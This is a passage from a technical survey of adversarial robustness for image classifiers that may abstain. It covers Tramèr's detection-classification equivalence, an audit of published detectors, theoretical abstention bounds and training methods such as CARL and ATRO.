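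Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof works only if the midpoint exists. It always exists for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but may not when the distance counts whole changes, such as the number of letters altered in a word. Suppose the only inputs are "cat" and "car", equally common and with different labels, and the budget is one letter. No other input lies within half a letter of either word, so a classifier that labels both correctly has no robust error at ε/2. But the attacker can turn each word into the other. A detector that labels both words fails on both, and a detector that abstains on one fails on that one, so its robust error with detection is at least 50%.

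The first theorem needs only the triangle inequality, but some attacks violate it. An adversarial patch is a block of altered pixels, like a sticker, and its size is usually the number of adjacent pixels it covers. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image do not add up to one patch of twice the size.

Turning a classifier into a detector also lowers clean accuracy. D abstains on every clean input within ε/2 of C's decision boundary, so its clean accuracy equals C's robust accuracy. If D searches for nearby inputs with a different label and misses one, it may accept a wrong answer. Certifying that C's label is constant within ε/2 avoids this mistake, but certification sometimes fails even where the label is constant, and D then abstains unnecessarily.

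### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check results for 14 published detectors, tested on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or the handwritten digits of MNIST. If a detector withstands all changes up to ε on some share of images, then a slow classifier can correctly label at least the same share under all changes up to ε/2. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the share implied for the slow classifier was higher than the best known classifier achieved.

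A detector that Miller, Wang and Kesidis published in 2019 shows how the check works. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 amount to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% for changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 2.9. If those results hold, the slow classifier would classify at least 75% of images correctly under any change of up to half that length, 1.45. That would more than double the 30% achieved by the best existing classifier, an improvement the detector's developers did not mention.

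When papers reported only how often the detector flagged clean images and how often it missed attacks, Tramèr added these two rates to the clean error to get an upper bound on the robust error with detection. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), this gives 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, so the robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The sum may count an image twice, so the papers' results could imply higher robust accuracy than Tramèr's figures.

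Only the detectors of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) and Jha and colleagues (2019) passed the check. Passing does not show that a detector works, since a modest claim can still be wrong. A detector by Yu and colleagues (2019) failed by just two percentage points.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
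| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes the 12 implied classifiers as far better than the state of the art. That description fits nine of them, which lead by 11 percentage points or more on every dataset in the audit. The other three lead by seven points or less. The comparison also relies on existing classifiers, and a classifier trained specifically for changes of 1.45 might do somewhat better than 30%.

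One claim in the audit could not have been right, regardless of the state of the art. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can turn one digit into another.

Tramèr found no such gap for certified defenses, whose reported accuracy is a proven minimum. The best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector, trained to have a provable option to abstain, reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr takes this as further evidence that abstaining roughly doubles the budget a defense can handle, but the comparison covers only one classifier and one detector, at two budgets each. The reduction is also less informative here, because unlimited computing time would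 certainly improve certified accuracy by making it possible to check every point in the ball.

### Whether an implied breakthrough means a wrong claim

The theorem does not prove any of the 12 claims wrong, since a detector's developers may have discovered a much better classifier without noticing. Tramèr considers a wrong claim more likely, partly because most developers tested their detectors with a fixed set of attacks that did not take the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke all ten detection methods they examined by designing attacks for each one. Some detectors in Tramèr's audit have also failed against stronger attacks. Many of the audited detectors apply a standard statistical test to a network's internal features, and it would be surprising if such a simple test provided the solution to robust classification.

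However, the implied classifier may need an enormous amount of computing time for each answer, so it would be a surprising breakthrough only if robust classification is hard even with unlimited time. Tramèr's main evidence that it is hard in this sense comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They proved that, for a simple kind of artificial data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one, whatever the training method. Their experiments on images found a similar gap. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is in classifying new images, which again suggests too little data rather than too little computation.

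Other theoretical results support the objection that computing time might matter. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs tasks that have robust classifiers but no efficient ones. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs tasks that need little data, but where finding a robust classifier takes too much computation. On tasks like these, a fast robust detector might exist even though a fast robust classifier does not exist or cannot feasibly be found.

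Tramèr replies that such tasks are unnatural. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so some efficient way of labeling them must exist. This answers the worry that no efficient robust classifier exists, but training might still be unable to find one. Tramèr's stronger reply is that the slow classifier has unlimited time only to search around the input with an already trained detector, so it is presumably weaker than a classifier with unlimited time for training.

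Experiments with image classifiers also support Tramèr's argument. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested defenses that run an optimization on each input before classifying it. None was significantly more robust than a fixed classifier, and some made the underlying classifier weaker.

Experiments with language models give the objection more support. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason. The success rate of a variety of attacks fell, in many cases toward zero, without any adversarial training for these tasks. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning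 made models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when models are already robust. None of these models carries out the search in Tramèr's proof, so the experiments do not show that this search would help, but they make it unsafe to assume that spending longer on an answer cannot improve robustness.

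Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task with many valid answers and prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that additional computation after seeing the question helps the defender. Attackers can fool any fixed model that the defender could train and publish within certain limits on computation, but not a defender who does this additional computation. The paper proves no such advantage for classification. An earlier version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), found that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. The single correct label matters because two different labels for the same input reveal an error, while two different texts may both be valid. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this setting,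 in which the attacker may send any input, not just a small change to a natural one.

Tramèr's inference is therefore convincing when the implied lead is large, the detector is simple and its developers tried only fixed attacks. It provides little evidence when the lead is two percentage points, and it would be less convincing if the detector itself did a lot of computation on each input.

### A narrower band of abstention

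A detector built by Tramèr's second construction abstains on every input within ε/2 of the decision boundary. It answers on an input just outside this band, but a tiny change to that input is enough to make it abstain. The robust error with detection does not count such an abstention as an error. Chen and colleagues studied what is possible under a stricter measure, R(ε, α), which counts an abstention as an error unless the change is larger than αε.

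Their Theorem 1 starts with any ordinary classifier C for two classes and a number δ between 0 and 1. The selective classifier f abstains within δε of C's decision boundary and otherwise returns C's label. Then

R(ε, α) of f ≤ R(ε′) of C, where ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε ),

and R(ε′) is the standard robust error.

The term (α + δ)ε covers forced abstentions. If a change of at most αε makes f abstain, the changed input is within δε of the boundary, so the original is within (α + δ)ε of it. The term (1 − δ)ε covers wrong acceptances. Suppose f accepts a wrong label at x″, which is at most ε from the clean input x. Because f accepts x″, C gives the same wrong label to every point within δε of x″. This includes the point a fraction 1 − δ of the way from x to x″, so C makes an error within (1 − δ)ε of x.

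With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, both terms equal ε/2, which gives Tramèr's factor of two. For other values of α, ε′ is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives δ = (1 − α)/2 and ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If the classifier has to answer correctly up to half the budget (α = 0.5), C must withstand changes of 0.75ε. At α = 1, C must withstand the full budget, so the option to abstain gains nothing.

A one-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Suppose C labels numbers from 0 upward as positive and numbers below 0 as negative. The attacker's budget is 8 and the band is 2, so δ = 1/4. A shift of 4 toward the boundary moves a positive input from 6 to 2, and f still labels it correctly because C labels everything from 0 to 4 as positive. A larger shift moves the input into the band, where f abstains. Even the largest shift, 8, moves it only to −2, which is still in the band. Shifts away from the boundary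 leave the answer correct. Without the option to abstain, any shift of more than 6 toward the boundary would produce a wrong label.

The table shows what happens to positive inputs at three distances from the boundary when the attacker shifts them toward it by up to 8. Tramèr chooses a band of 4 for this budget.

| Input's distance from the boundary | No abstention | Band of 2 | Band of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
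| 4 | right up to 4, then wrong | right up to 2, abstains up to 6, then wrong | right if unchanged, otherwise abstains |
| 6 | right up to 6, then wrong | right up to 4, then abstains | right up to 2, then abstains |
| 9 | always right | right up to 7, then abstains | right up to 5, then abstains |

The wider band protects the input at 4 from a wrong acceptance, but it makes abstentions easier to force on the other two inputs. For the input at 9, both bands do harm and have no benefit.

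Whether abstaining helps therefore depends on how many inputs lie at each distance from the boundary. Chen and colleagues work this out for a classifier C that makes no errors on clean inputs. With a budget of 8 and a band of 2, the attacker can cause a wrong answer on any input closer than 6 to the boundary, whether or not the classifier may abstain. Between 6 and 8, the band replaces wrong answers with abstentions. Between 8 and 10, the band lets the attacker force abstentions on inputs that C would classify correctly under every attack.

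The linear ramp penalty here reaches 0 at a shift of 8. A shift of about r − 2 is enough to make f abstain on an input at distance r, so the penalty for that input is 1 − (r − 2)/8. This is 0.5 at a distance of 6, 0.25 at 8 and 0 at 10. If the inputs are spread evenly between 6 and 10, the total robust loss is 0.25 with the band and 0.5 without it. If they all lie between 8 and 10, the band raises the loss from 0 to 0.125.

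Chen and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, in the sense that for every α there are data and a classifier C for which no selective classifier has a lower error than the bound. Their example uses two inputs with opposite labels, so close together that every classifier fails on at least one (the printed version omits one of the two). C's error in this example is the same at every budget from 0 to ε′, so the example does not show whether the bound would still hold with a smaller ε′.

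A different pair of inputs settles this for the best choice of δ. If ε = 8 and α = 0.5, then ε′ = 6. The two inputs have opposite labels and lie 11 apart on a line. An ordinary classifier with its boundary halfway between them is right for all shifts up to 5. One point between them is 4 from the left input and 7 from the right. To succeed on the left input, a selective classifier must give this point the left input's label, because a shift of 4 is within αε. But the attacker can also reach the point from the right input, where accepting it with that label is an error. Every selective classifier therefore fails on at least one of the two inputs, so the theorem would be false with ε′ = 5.

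The practical defense that Chen and colleagues built on the theorem uses PGD to look for a nearby change of label, since an exact check would be too slow. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) apply Tramèr's second construction to a defender who sees a whole batch of test inputs, possibly altered, before choosing a classifier. Their band is ε/3 wide. Let q be the point one third of the way from a clean input to its altered version. The ball of radius ε/3 around q touches the ball of the same radius around the altered input. If the classifier is right throughout the first ball and its label is constant throughout the second, that label must be right. But the defender does not know the clean input and so cannot locate q. The method therefore has to require a constant label everywhere q might be, and sometimes no classifier can satisfy this.

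A practical version of the method reached 73.9% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It still reached 72.5% when Palumbo and colleagues left the test inputs out of the training objective, so most of its performance did not depend on them. They also applied Tramèr's check to their result and found that it stayed below 79%, which they call a theoretical upper bound. That figure is only the accuracy of the best classifier known at the time for a budget of 4/255, so a better classifier would raise it. The check also does not fit this defense well, because Tramèr's proof relies on searching around an input with one fixed detector, while this defense trains a new one for each batch.

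## Proofs that abstaining helps against other kinds of adversary

Tramèr's factor of two applies to a fixed classifier and an attacker who can move each input only a limited distance. Under other rules, a learner that is certain to fail when it must always answer can succeed if it may abstain. The proofs differ in what the attacker may do, what the learner sees before it answers, and which abstentions count as errors.

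### Unlimited movement in random directions

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, before it assigns a label. A tiny change to the image can move the features a long way. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only in random directions. In the simplest case, the attacker can pick any point on one random line through the input's position in feature space. The attacker knows the classifier, the line and the true label, which the attack does not change. The classifier receives only the final point.

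A classifier that always answers fails against this adversary, however well separated the classes are. If a ball in feature space is large enough, shifting its center to a typical input hardly changes which points it contains. The classifier assigns at least one class to no more than half of this ball. For an input of that class, a random point in the ball has a different label with probability about 1/2 or more, so moving the input in a random direction leads to a wrong label at least about half the time. Changing the decision boundary to protect this class makes another class vulnerable.

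The random direction matters because a classifier that always answers might withstand the attack if the attacker could change just one feature. Suppose one class sits at (1, 1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1, −1). The classifier can give the first label to every point with at least two coordinates equal to 1, and the second to every point with at least two equal to −1. Changing one coordinate of either of these points then never changes its label.

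Abstaining helps because the classifier no longer has to label the whole space. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbor rule: find the closest training example in feature space, return its label if it is within a distance τ, and abstain otherwise. To cause a wrong acceptance, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class. Let r be the distance to the nearest such example, m the number of training examples and n the number of features. Then

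probability of a wrong acceptance ≤ m · (τ/r)^(n−1).

With 50,000 training examples and 20 features, the bound is about 10% for τ = r/2 and about two in ten million for τ = r/4. At τ = 3r/4 it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 512 features, the bound is about two in ten million even at τ = 0.95r, because a random line in so many dimensions almost always misses a given target. A similar bound holds when the attacker can move within a random plane or a larger subspace, as long as its dimension is well below n.

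A smaller threshold also makes the classifier abstain on more natural inputs. Suppose N balls of radius τ/2 cover all but a fraction δ of the natural inputs, and each ball contains at least a fraction β of them. With (1/β) · ln(N/γ) random training examples, every ball contains at least one example with probability 1 − γ. Any input in a ball is then within τ of a training example, so the classifier abstains on at most a fraction δ of natural inputs. For 1,000 balls that each contain at least 0.05% of the inputs, and γ = 1%, about 23,000 examples are enough. Halving τ halves the radius of the balls, so covering the same inputs usually takes more balls and more examples.

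This model doesn't count abstentions on attacked inputs as errors, and the attacker can always force one by moving far enough along the line. The guarantee therefore covers only inputs that the classifier accepts and misclassifies. Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction, and its weak point is the assumption that the attack direction is random. A real white-box attacker looks for a change to the image that moves its features toward another class. If the network allows such a change, the theorem doesn't apply.

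### Arbitrary test inputs that arrive as a batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker replace test inputs with anything. For example, a spammer might cover a banned image with a large colored rectangle. A prediction is correct if it matches the replacement's true label, and the rule that determines true labels does not change.

The learner receives n labeled training examples from the ordinary distribution and trains a classifier. The attacker, who knows everything so far, then alters as many of the n inputs in a test batch as they like. The learner sees the whole batch, without labels, before it decides where to abstain. Using unlabeled test inputs in this way is called transduction.

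The learner needs the option to abstain because it would otherwise have to guess the labels of inputs unlike anything in its training data. It also needs the batch, because without it the learner would have to decide in advance which inputs to abstain on. An attacker who found a single input that the learner wrongly accepted could then fill the whole test set with copies of it.

Intervals on a line show how the batch helps. Suppose the numbers inside some unknown interval are positive, all others are negative, and every training example is negative. The interval must then lie in a gap between training examples. The learner abstains in every gap that holds more than k test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. It makes at most k errors, because the interval lies in one gap. It also rarely abstains on unaltered inputs, since these come from the same distribution as the training examples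 and more than k of them seldom fall in one gap.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, works with any class of classifiers of limited complexity. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 2 for intervals. Rejectron assumes that the class contains the true rule, and proceeds as follows:

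1. Choose a classifier h from the class that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still due an answer.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

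The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule agrees with h on all training examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2. Suppose h still answered more than a share ε of the batch incorrectly. The true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so the algorithm could not have stopped.

Rejectron limits false abstentions by never abstaining on the training examples. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a small number of classifiers defines the whole region where it abstains. A region this simple that contains none of the n training examples probably contains few other inputs from the same distribution.

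Choosing ε to balance the two limits gives one bound for both. With probability 1 − δ, the errors and the false abstentions are each at most

√( 2d · log₂(2n) / n ) + log₂(1/δ) / n,

as a share of the batch. For d = 10, this is about 6% with 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs, and about 2% with a million of each. A smaller ε lowers the errors, but false abstentions grow in proportion to 1/ε. When nobody alters the inputs, error can fall in proportion to d/n instead of its square root. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabeled test inputs.

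The bound does not limit selective risk, because it counts errors as a share of the whole batch, not of the answered inputs. If an attacker replaces every input and Rejectron abstains on 95% of them, a bound of 6% allows all the remaining answers to be wrong.

### Injected inputs in a stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must respond to each input as it arrives. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker may insert any number of other inputs among them, and the learner never finds out which ones were inserted. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, even for injected inputs. Wrong answers count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on clean ones.

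A processor that predicts which way a program will branch receives the true outcome moments later. A wrong prediction wastes work, and abstaining on ordinary programs gives up a gain in speed.

When learning a threshold on a line, the learner knows the largest number labeled negative so far and the smallest labeled positive, but not how the numbers between them are labeled. An attacker can keep injecting inputs from this gap. A learner that always answers can then make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rounds, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1. A learner that abstains in the gap makes no mistakes. It also rarely abstains on clean inputs, because a clean input falls in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier clean input on its side. The probability of this is at most 2/n for the n-th clean input, so the expected number of abstentions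 over a million clean inputs is at most about 28. Injected inputs cannot raise this bound, because they come with correct labels and so can only narrow the gap.

For richer classes, abstaining whenever the label is in doubt is too cautious. If positive inputs can lie in two separate intervals and inputs very rarely fall in the second, the learner can never rule that interval out and would keep abstaining. The learner should sometimes answer and learn from its mistakes. Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm for this that assumes the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved on it.

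Let V be the set of classifiers that fit all labels so far, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

where β is a number it chooses. For each new input, it computes the value of Θ that would remain after either label. If both values are above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave the larger value.

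Each mistake leaves Θ at the smaller value, which cuts it by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3) mistakes, whatever the attacker injects.

The limit on abstentions follows from the overlap between the two values of Θ. If V can label k inputs in every way with either label on the new input, it can label all k + 1 inputs in every way. The two values for a clean input therefore sum to at most (1 + 1/β) · Θ on average. The learner abstains only if the sum exceeds 1.5 · Θ, so it abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. This bound need not hold for injected inputs, but the learner may abstain on all of them without penalty.

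Over a million rounds, with d = 10 and β equal to the number of rounds, these bounds allow about 480 mistakes and an average of two clean abstentions. The original algorithm's bounds, about d² · log T mistakes in T rounds and 6d abstentions, allow about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that when the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, mistakes and clean abstentions together must grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension, with totals that grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. In the example above, √(dT) is about 3,200. This result assumes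 that the attacker fixes all injections in advance. Against an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers, the guarantees cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

All these results require error-free labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the proofs of Goel and colleagues and extends their approach to thresholds with randomly flipped labels. Because any label may be wrong, a single one can no longer rule out a threshold, and the learner needs a rule for how much evidence justifies narrowing the range of candidate thresholds. The thesis bounds the expected number of mistakes and abstentions for thresholds, but not for richer classes.

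### The cost of a wider region of abstention

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) study what a given classifier loses by abstaining more often. Their classifier separates two classes with a fixed boundary, and its designer knows how the clean inputs of each class are distributed. The attacker may change these distributions in any way. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it mislabels, so abstaining on an altered input does not count as an error.

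The theorem holds for any choice of the region where the classifier abstains. Enlarging this region raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, because clean inputs in the added part that the classifier used to label correctly become errors, while altered inputs that it used to mislabel stop being errors. When the decision boundary is fixed, the classifier can remove a wrong answer only by abstaining.

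For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centered at −2 and 2. The boundary is at 0, and the attacker shifts every input by 1.5 toward the other class.

| Classifier abstains between | Nominal error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| −2 and 2 | 50.0% | 0.6% |

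For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues also show that, at every edge of the best abstention region, widening the region slightly must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, the designer could widen the region at one edge and narrow it at another, lowering adversarial error without raising nominal error.

The theorem compares regions against the same altered inputs, but an attacker who knows the new region may be able to choose inputs that avoid it. The adversarial error of the strongest attack still cannot rise, but it may stay the same, in which case the extra abstentions bring no benefit. The theorem also keeps the boundary fixed, although better training might lower both errors at once. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that a classifier that always answers could match both errors with a different boundary, so the theorem does not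 prove that abstaining is better than moving the boundary.

### An experiment with batches of images

Rejectron's guarantee is of little use for deep networks. With the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, its bound is below 100% only if the VC dimension is below about 1,500, and deep networks have far higher VC dimensions. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant of Rejectron on CIFAR-10 against an attacker limited to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The variant reached a robust accuracy of 14.5% at a setting where it never abstained, and close to zero at other settings.

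Their own method, the batch defense from the previous section, did much better, reaching 81.6% at the same budget with a larger network than the one that scored 73.9%. The defender trains a new network for each batch, using the labeled training images and rewarding predictions on the batch that stay the same under small changes to the images. The finished classifier abstains on an image if PGD finds a different label within 2/255 of it.

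The attacker knows this procedure but not the random choices made during training, and must finalize the altered images before the final network is trained. Over ten rounds, the attacker therefore trains imitations of the defender's network and adjusts the images to fool them. The attacker leaves an image unaltered if that seems more likely to cause an error, because abstaining counts against the defender only on unaltered images.

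Palumbo and colleagues compare the 81.6% with the best ordinary robust accuracy at the time, 71.1%, but the two numbers measure different things. The classifier abstained on 11.1% of the images, and most of these abstentions may count as successes in the 81.6%. Without them, the share of images labeled correctly could be as low as 70.5%. On CIFAR-100, the defense scored 57.9% with 17.1% abstentions, so this share could be as low as 40.8%, compared with 42.7% for the best ordinary classifier. An attacker who only wanted to force abstentions could probably lower both shares further, so they are not ordinary robust accuracies either.

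The attacker's access also differs. An ordinary test attacks the finished network directly, while the attacker in the batch defense's test had to rely on imitations of it. A smaller network with adversarial training and an option to abstain scored 63.4% in an ordinary test, and the batch defense scored 73.9% in its own test with the same architecture. Part of that gap may come from hiding the final network rather than from what the defender learns from the batch. The batch defense also takes a lot of computation, because it repeats the training for every batch and works best with batches about as large as the training set.

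### Why the factor of two still holds

These results are consistent with Tramèr's equivalence. His slow classifier deals with an abstention by searching the inputs the attacker might have started from. In Balcan and colleagues' model, those inputs lie along a line whose direction the classifier does not know, and searching in every direction would find training examples from all classes. If the classifier knew the line, it could search along it and would usually recover the right label without abstaining.

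Goldwasser and colleagues and Goel and colleagues set no limit on the distance between the original and altered inputs, and they define a correct answer differently from Tramèr. In Tramèr's definition, an altered input keeps the label of the original, so if an attacker with no distance limit replaced a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, the answer "dog" would be an error. Under the other two papers' definitions, "dog" would be correct. Al Makdah and colleagues compare regions of abstention around one fixed boundary, and Tramèr's construction loses clean accuracy in such a region.

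The batch experiment comes closest to conflicting with Tramèr's result, because its attacker makes the same small changes as Tramèr's. Its 81.6% exceeds the supposed upper bound of 79% mentioned earlier, but that bound assumes a fixed detector.

Palumbo and colleagues found almost exactly the same factor of two when they tested fixed networks without the batch. An adversarially trained network labeled 56.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD attacks of up to 4/255. A network trained for the same budget but allowed to abstain also scored 56.4%, under attacks of up to 8/255. For a larger network, the figures were 60.2% without abstaining and 60.1% with it.

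## Training methods that teach a classifier when to abstain under attack

The detector in Tramèr's second construction searches around every input before it answers, which takes time, and abstains within the same distance of the decision boundary everywhere. A network can instead learn during training where to abstain, so it needs no search at test time. The evidence for such methods is experimental and comes mostly from their developers.

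Ordinary adversarial training looks for the network parameters that minimize

E( max of L(f(x′), y) over x′ in B(x, ε) ),

where the loss L is low only if the network gives the true label y a high probability. If the network may abstain, the loss on attacked inputs should be low for an abstention too. The attack used in training must also change, because it now has to find inputs that the network accepts and mislabels. The objective also needs a term for clean inputs, so that the network does not learn to abstain on everything.

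### An extra output for abstaining

Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), the method of Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, makes abstaining on attacked inputs free. The network gets one extra output, for abstaining, beside the outputs for the labels, and it abstains when this output is the largest. Training aims to minimize

natural error + λ · adversarial error.

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network mislabels or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which some allowed change makes the network give a wrong label instead of abstaining. A larger λ puts more weight on reducing adversarial error.

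Neither error has a useful gradient, so training minimizes smooth substitutes. On a clean input, the loss is the usual −log p(y). On an attacked input, it is one of these:

- sum loss: −log( p(y) + p(abstain) )
- product loss: ( −log p(y) ) · ( −log p(abstain) )

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 10% to the true label and 85% to abstention. The usual loss would be 2.3, and training would strongly push the true label's probability up. The sum loss is 0.05 and the product loss is 0.37, so training with either one changes the network very little.

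Attacks that maximized these losses directly often failed because the gradients stopped pointing toward wrong acceptances. The training attack therefore raises the strongest wrong label's logit above the logits of both the true label and abstention. A second version starts by attacking only the true label and gradually shifts to the first version's goal. Networks trained against one version tended to be weak against the other, so training picks one at random each time.

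Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with an adversarially trained classifier that abstains if PGD finds a different label within a fixed margin. This baseline is an early version of the band that Tramèr later used. The table gives the comparison's results, in percent, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Defense | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
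| No margin | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Margin 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Margin 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

With the product loss and λ = 1/2, CARL beats the 4/255 margin classifier by only one point in adversarial error and 1.5 points in clean accuracy, but it makes far fewer mistakes on clean images, 1.3% against 7.0%. The comparison may understate CARL's robustness, because CARL faced six attacks, with an image counted as an error if any of them succeeded, while the margin classifier faced only one. The strongest single attack on that CARL network produced an error of 22.3%, compared with 28.2% for all six combined. On MNIST, Laidlaw and Feizi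 reported that CARL had less than half the margin classifier's adversarial error at the same natural error.

Both defenses reduce adversarial error to about 12% on CIFAR-10, but to do so they abstain on almost half of the clean images.

### A fixed price for every abstention

CARL does nothing to stop an attacker from forcing abstentions, whereas ATRO (adversarial training with a rejection option; Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) penalizes them. ATRO trains two functions, f and r, for binary classification with labels y = 1 and y = −1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the classifier abstains if r(x) ≤ 0. Because r is separate from f, the classifier can abstain in regions that no threshold on the size of f(x) would identify.

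Training aims to minimize the total robust loss, with a constant penalty c for abstaining and a penalty of 1 for a wrong acceptance. The value of c must lie between 0 and 1/2. At 1/2 or more, abstaining would be no better than guessing at random between two classes, which has an expected penalty of 1/2.

For training, Kato and colleagues replace the cost with a continuous upper bound,

max( 1 + s · (r(x) − y · f(x)), c · (1 − t · r(x)), 0 ),

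where s and t are positive constants. The first term is large when r accepts an input and f favors the wrong label. The second is large when r clearly rejects an input. PGD searches for the change that makes the larger of the two as large as possible, so the network practices against wrong acceptances and forced abstentions together.

For linear f and r, they prove a bound on how far a closely related loss on new inputs can exceed the loss on n training examples. The part of the bound that depends on the attack grows with ε and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They prove no such bound for neural networks, because it would require the exact worst change to each input.

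In one test on a small dataset of credit applications, the training attacks had size 0.001. Under test attacks of size 0.01, ATRO with c = 0.2 had a reported error of 13.1% and abstained on 15.1% of inputs, while adversarial training without abstention had an error of 23.7%. When the test attacks grew to 0.1, they pushed r above zero on every input, so ATRO never abstained and got 55.3% wrong, as did the methods without its protection.

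The experiment with deep networks is weak evidence that the option to abstain helps. The task was to tell airplanes from other images in CIFAR-10. Under attacks of size 8/255, ATRO had an error of 16.7%, against 32.7% for a network that could also abstain but had no adversarial training. ATRO abstained on 3.8% of the images and the other network on 4.1%, so most of the 16-point gap must come from adversarial training. An error of 16.7% is also high for this task. If airplanes made up a tenth of the test images, as they do in the full dataset, a program that always answered "not an airplane" would have an error of only 10% under any attack.

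### Confidence that fades with distance

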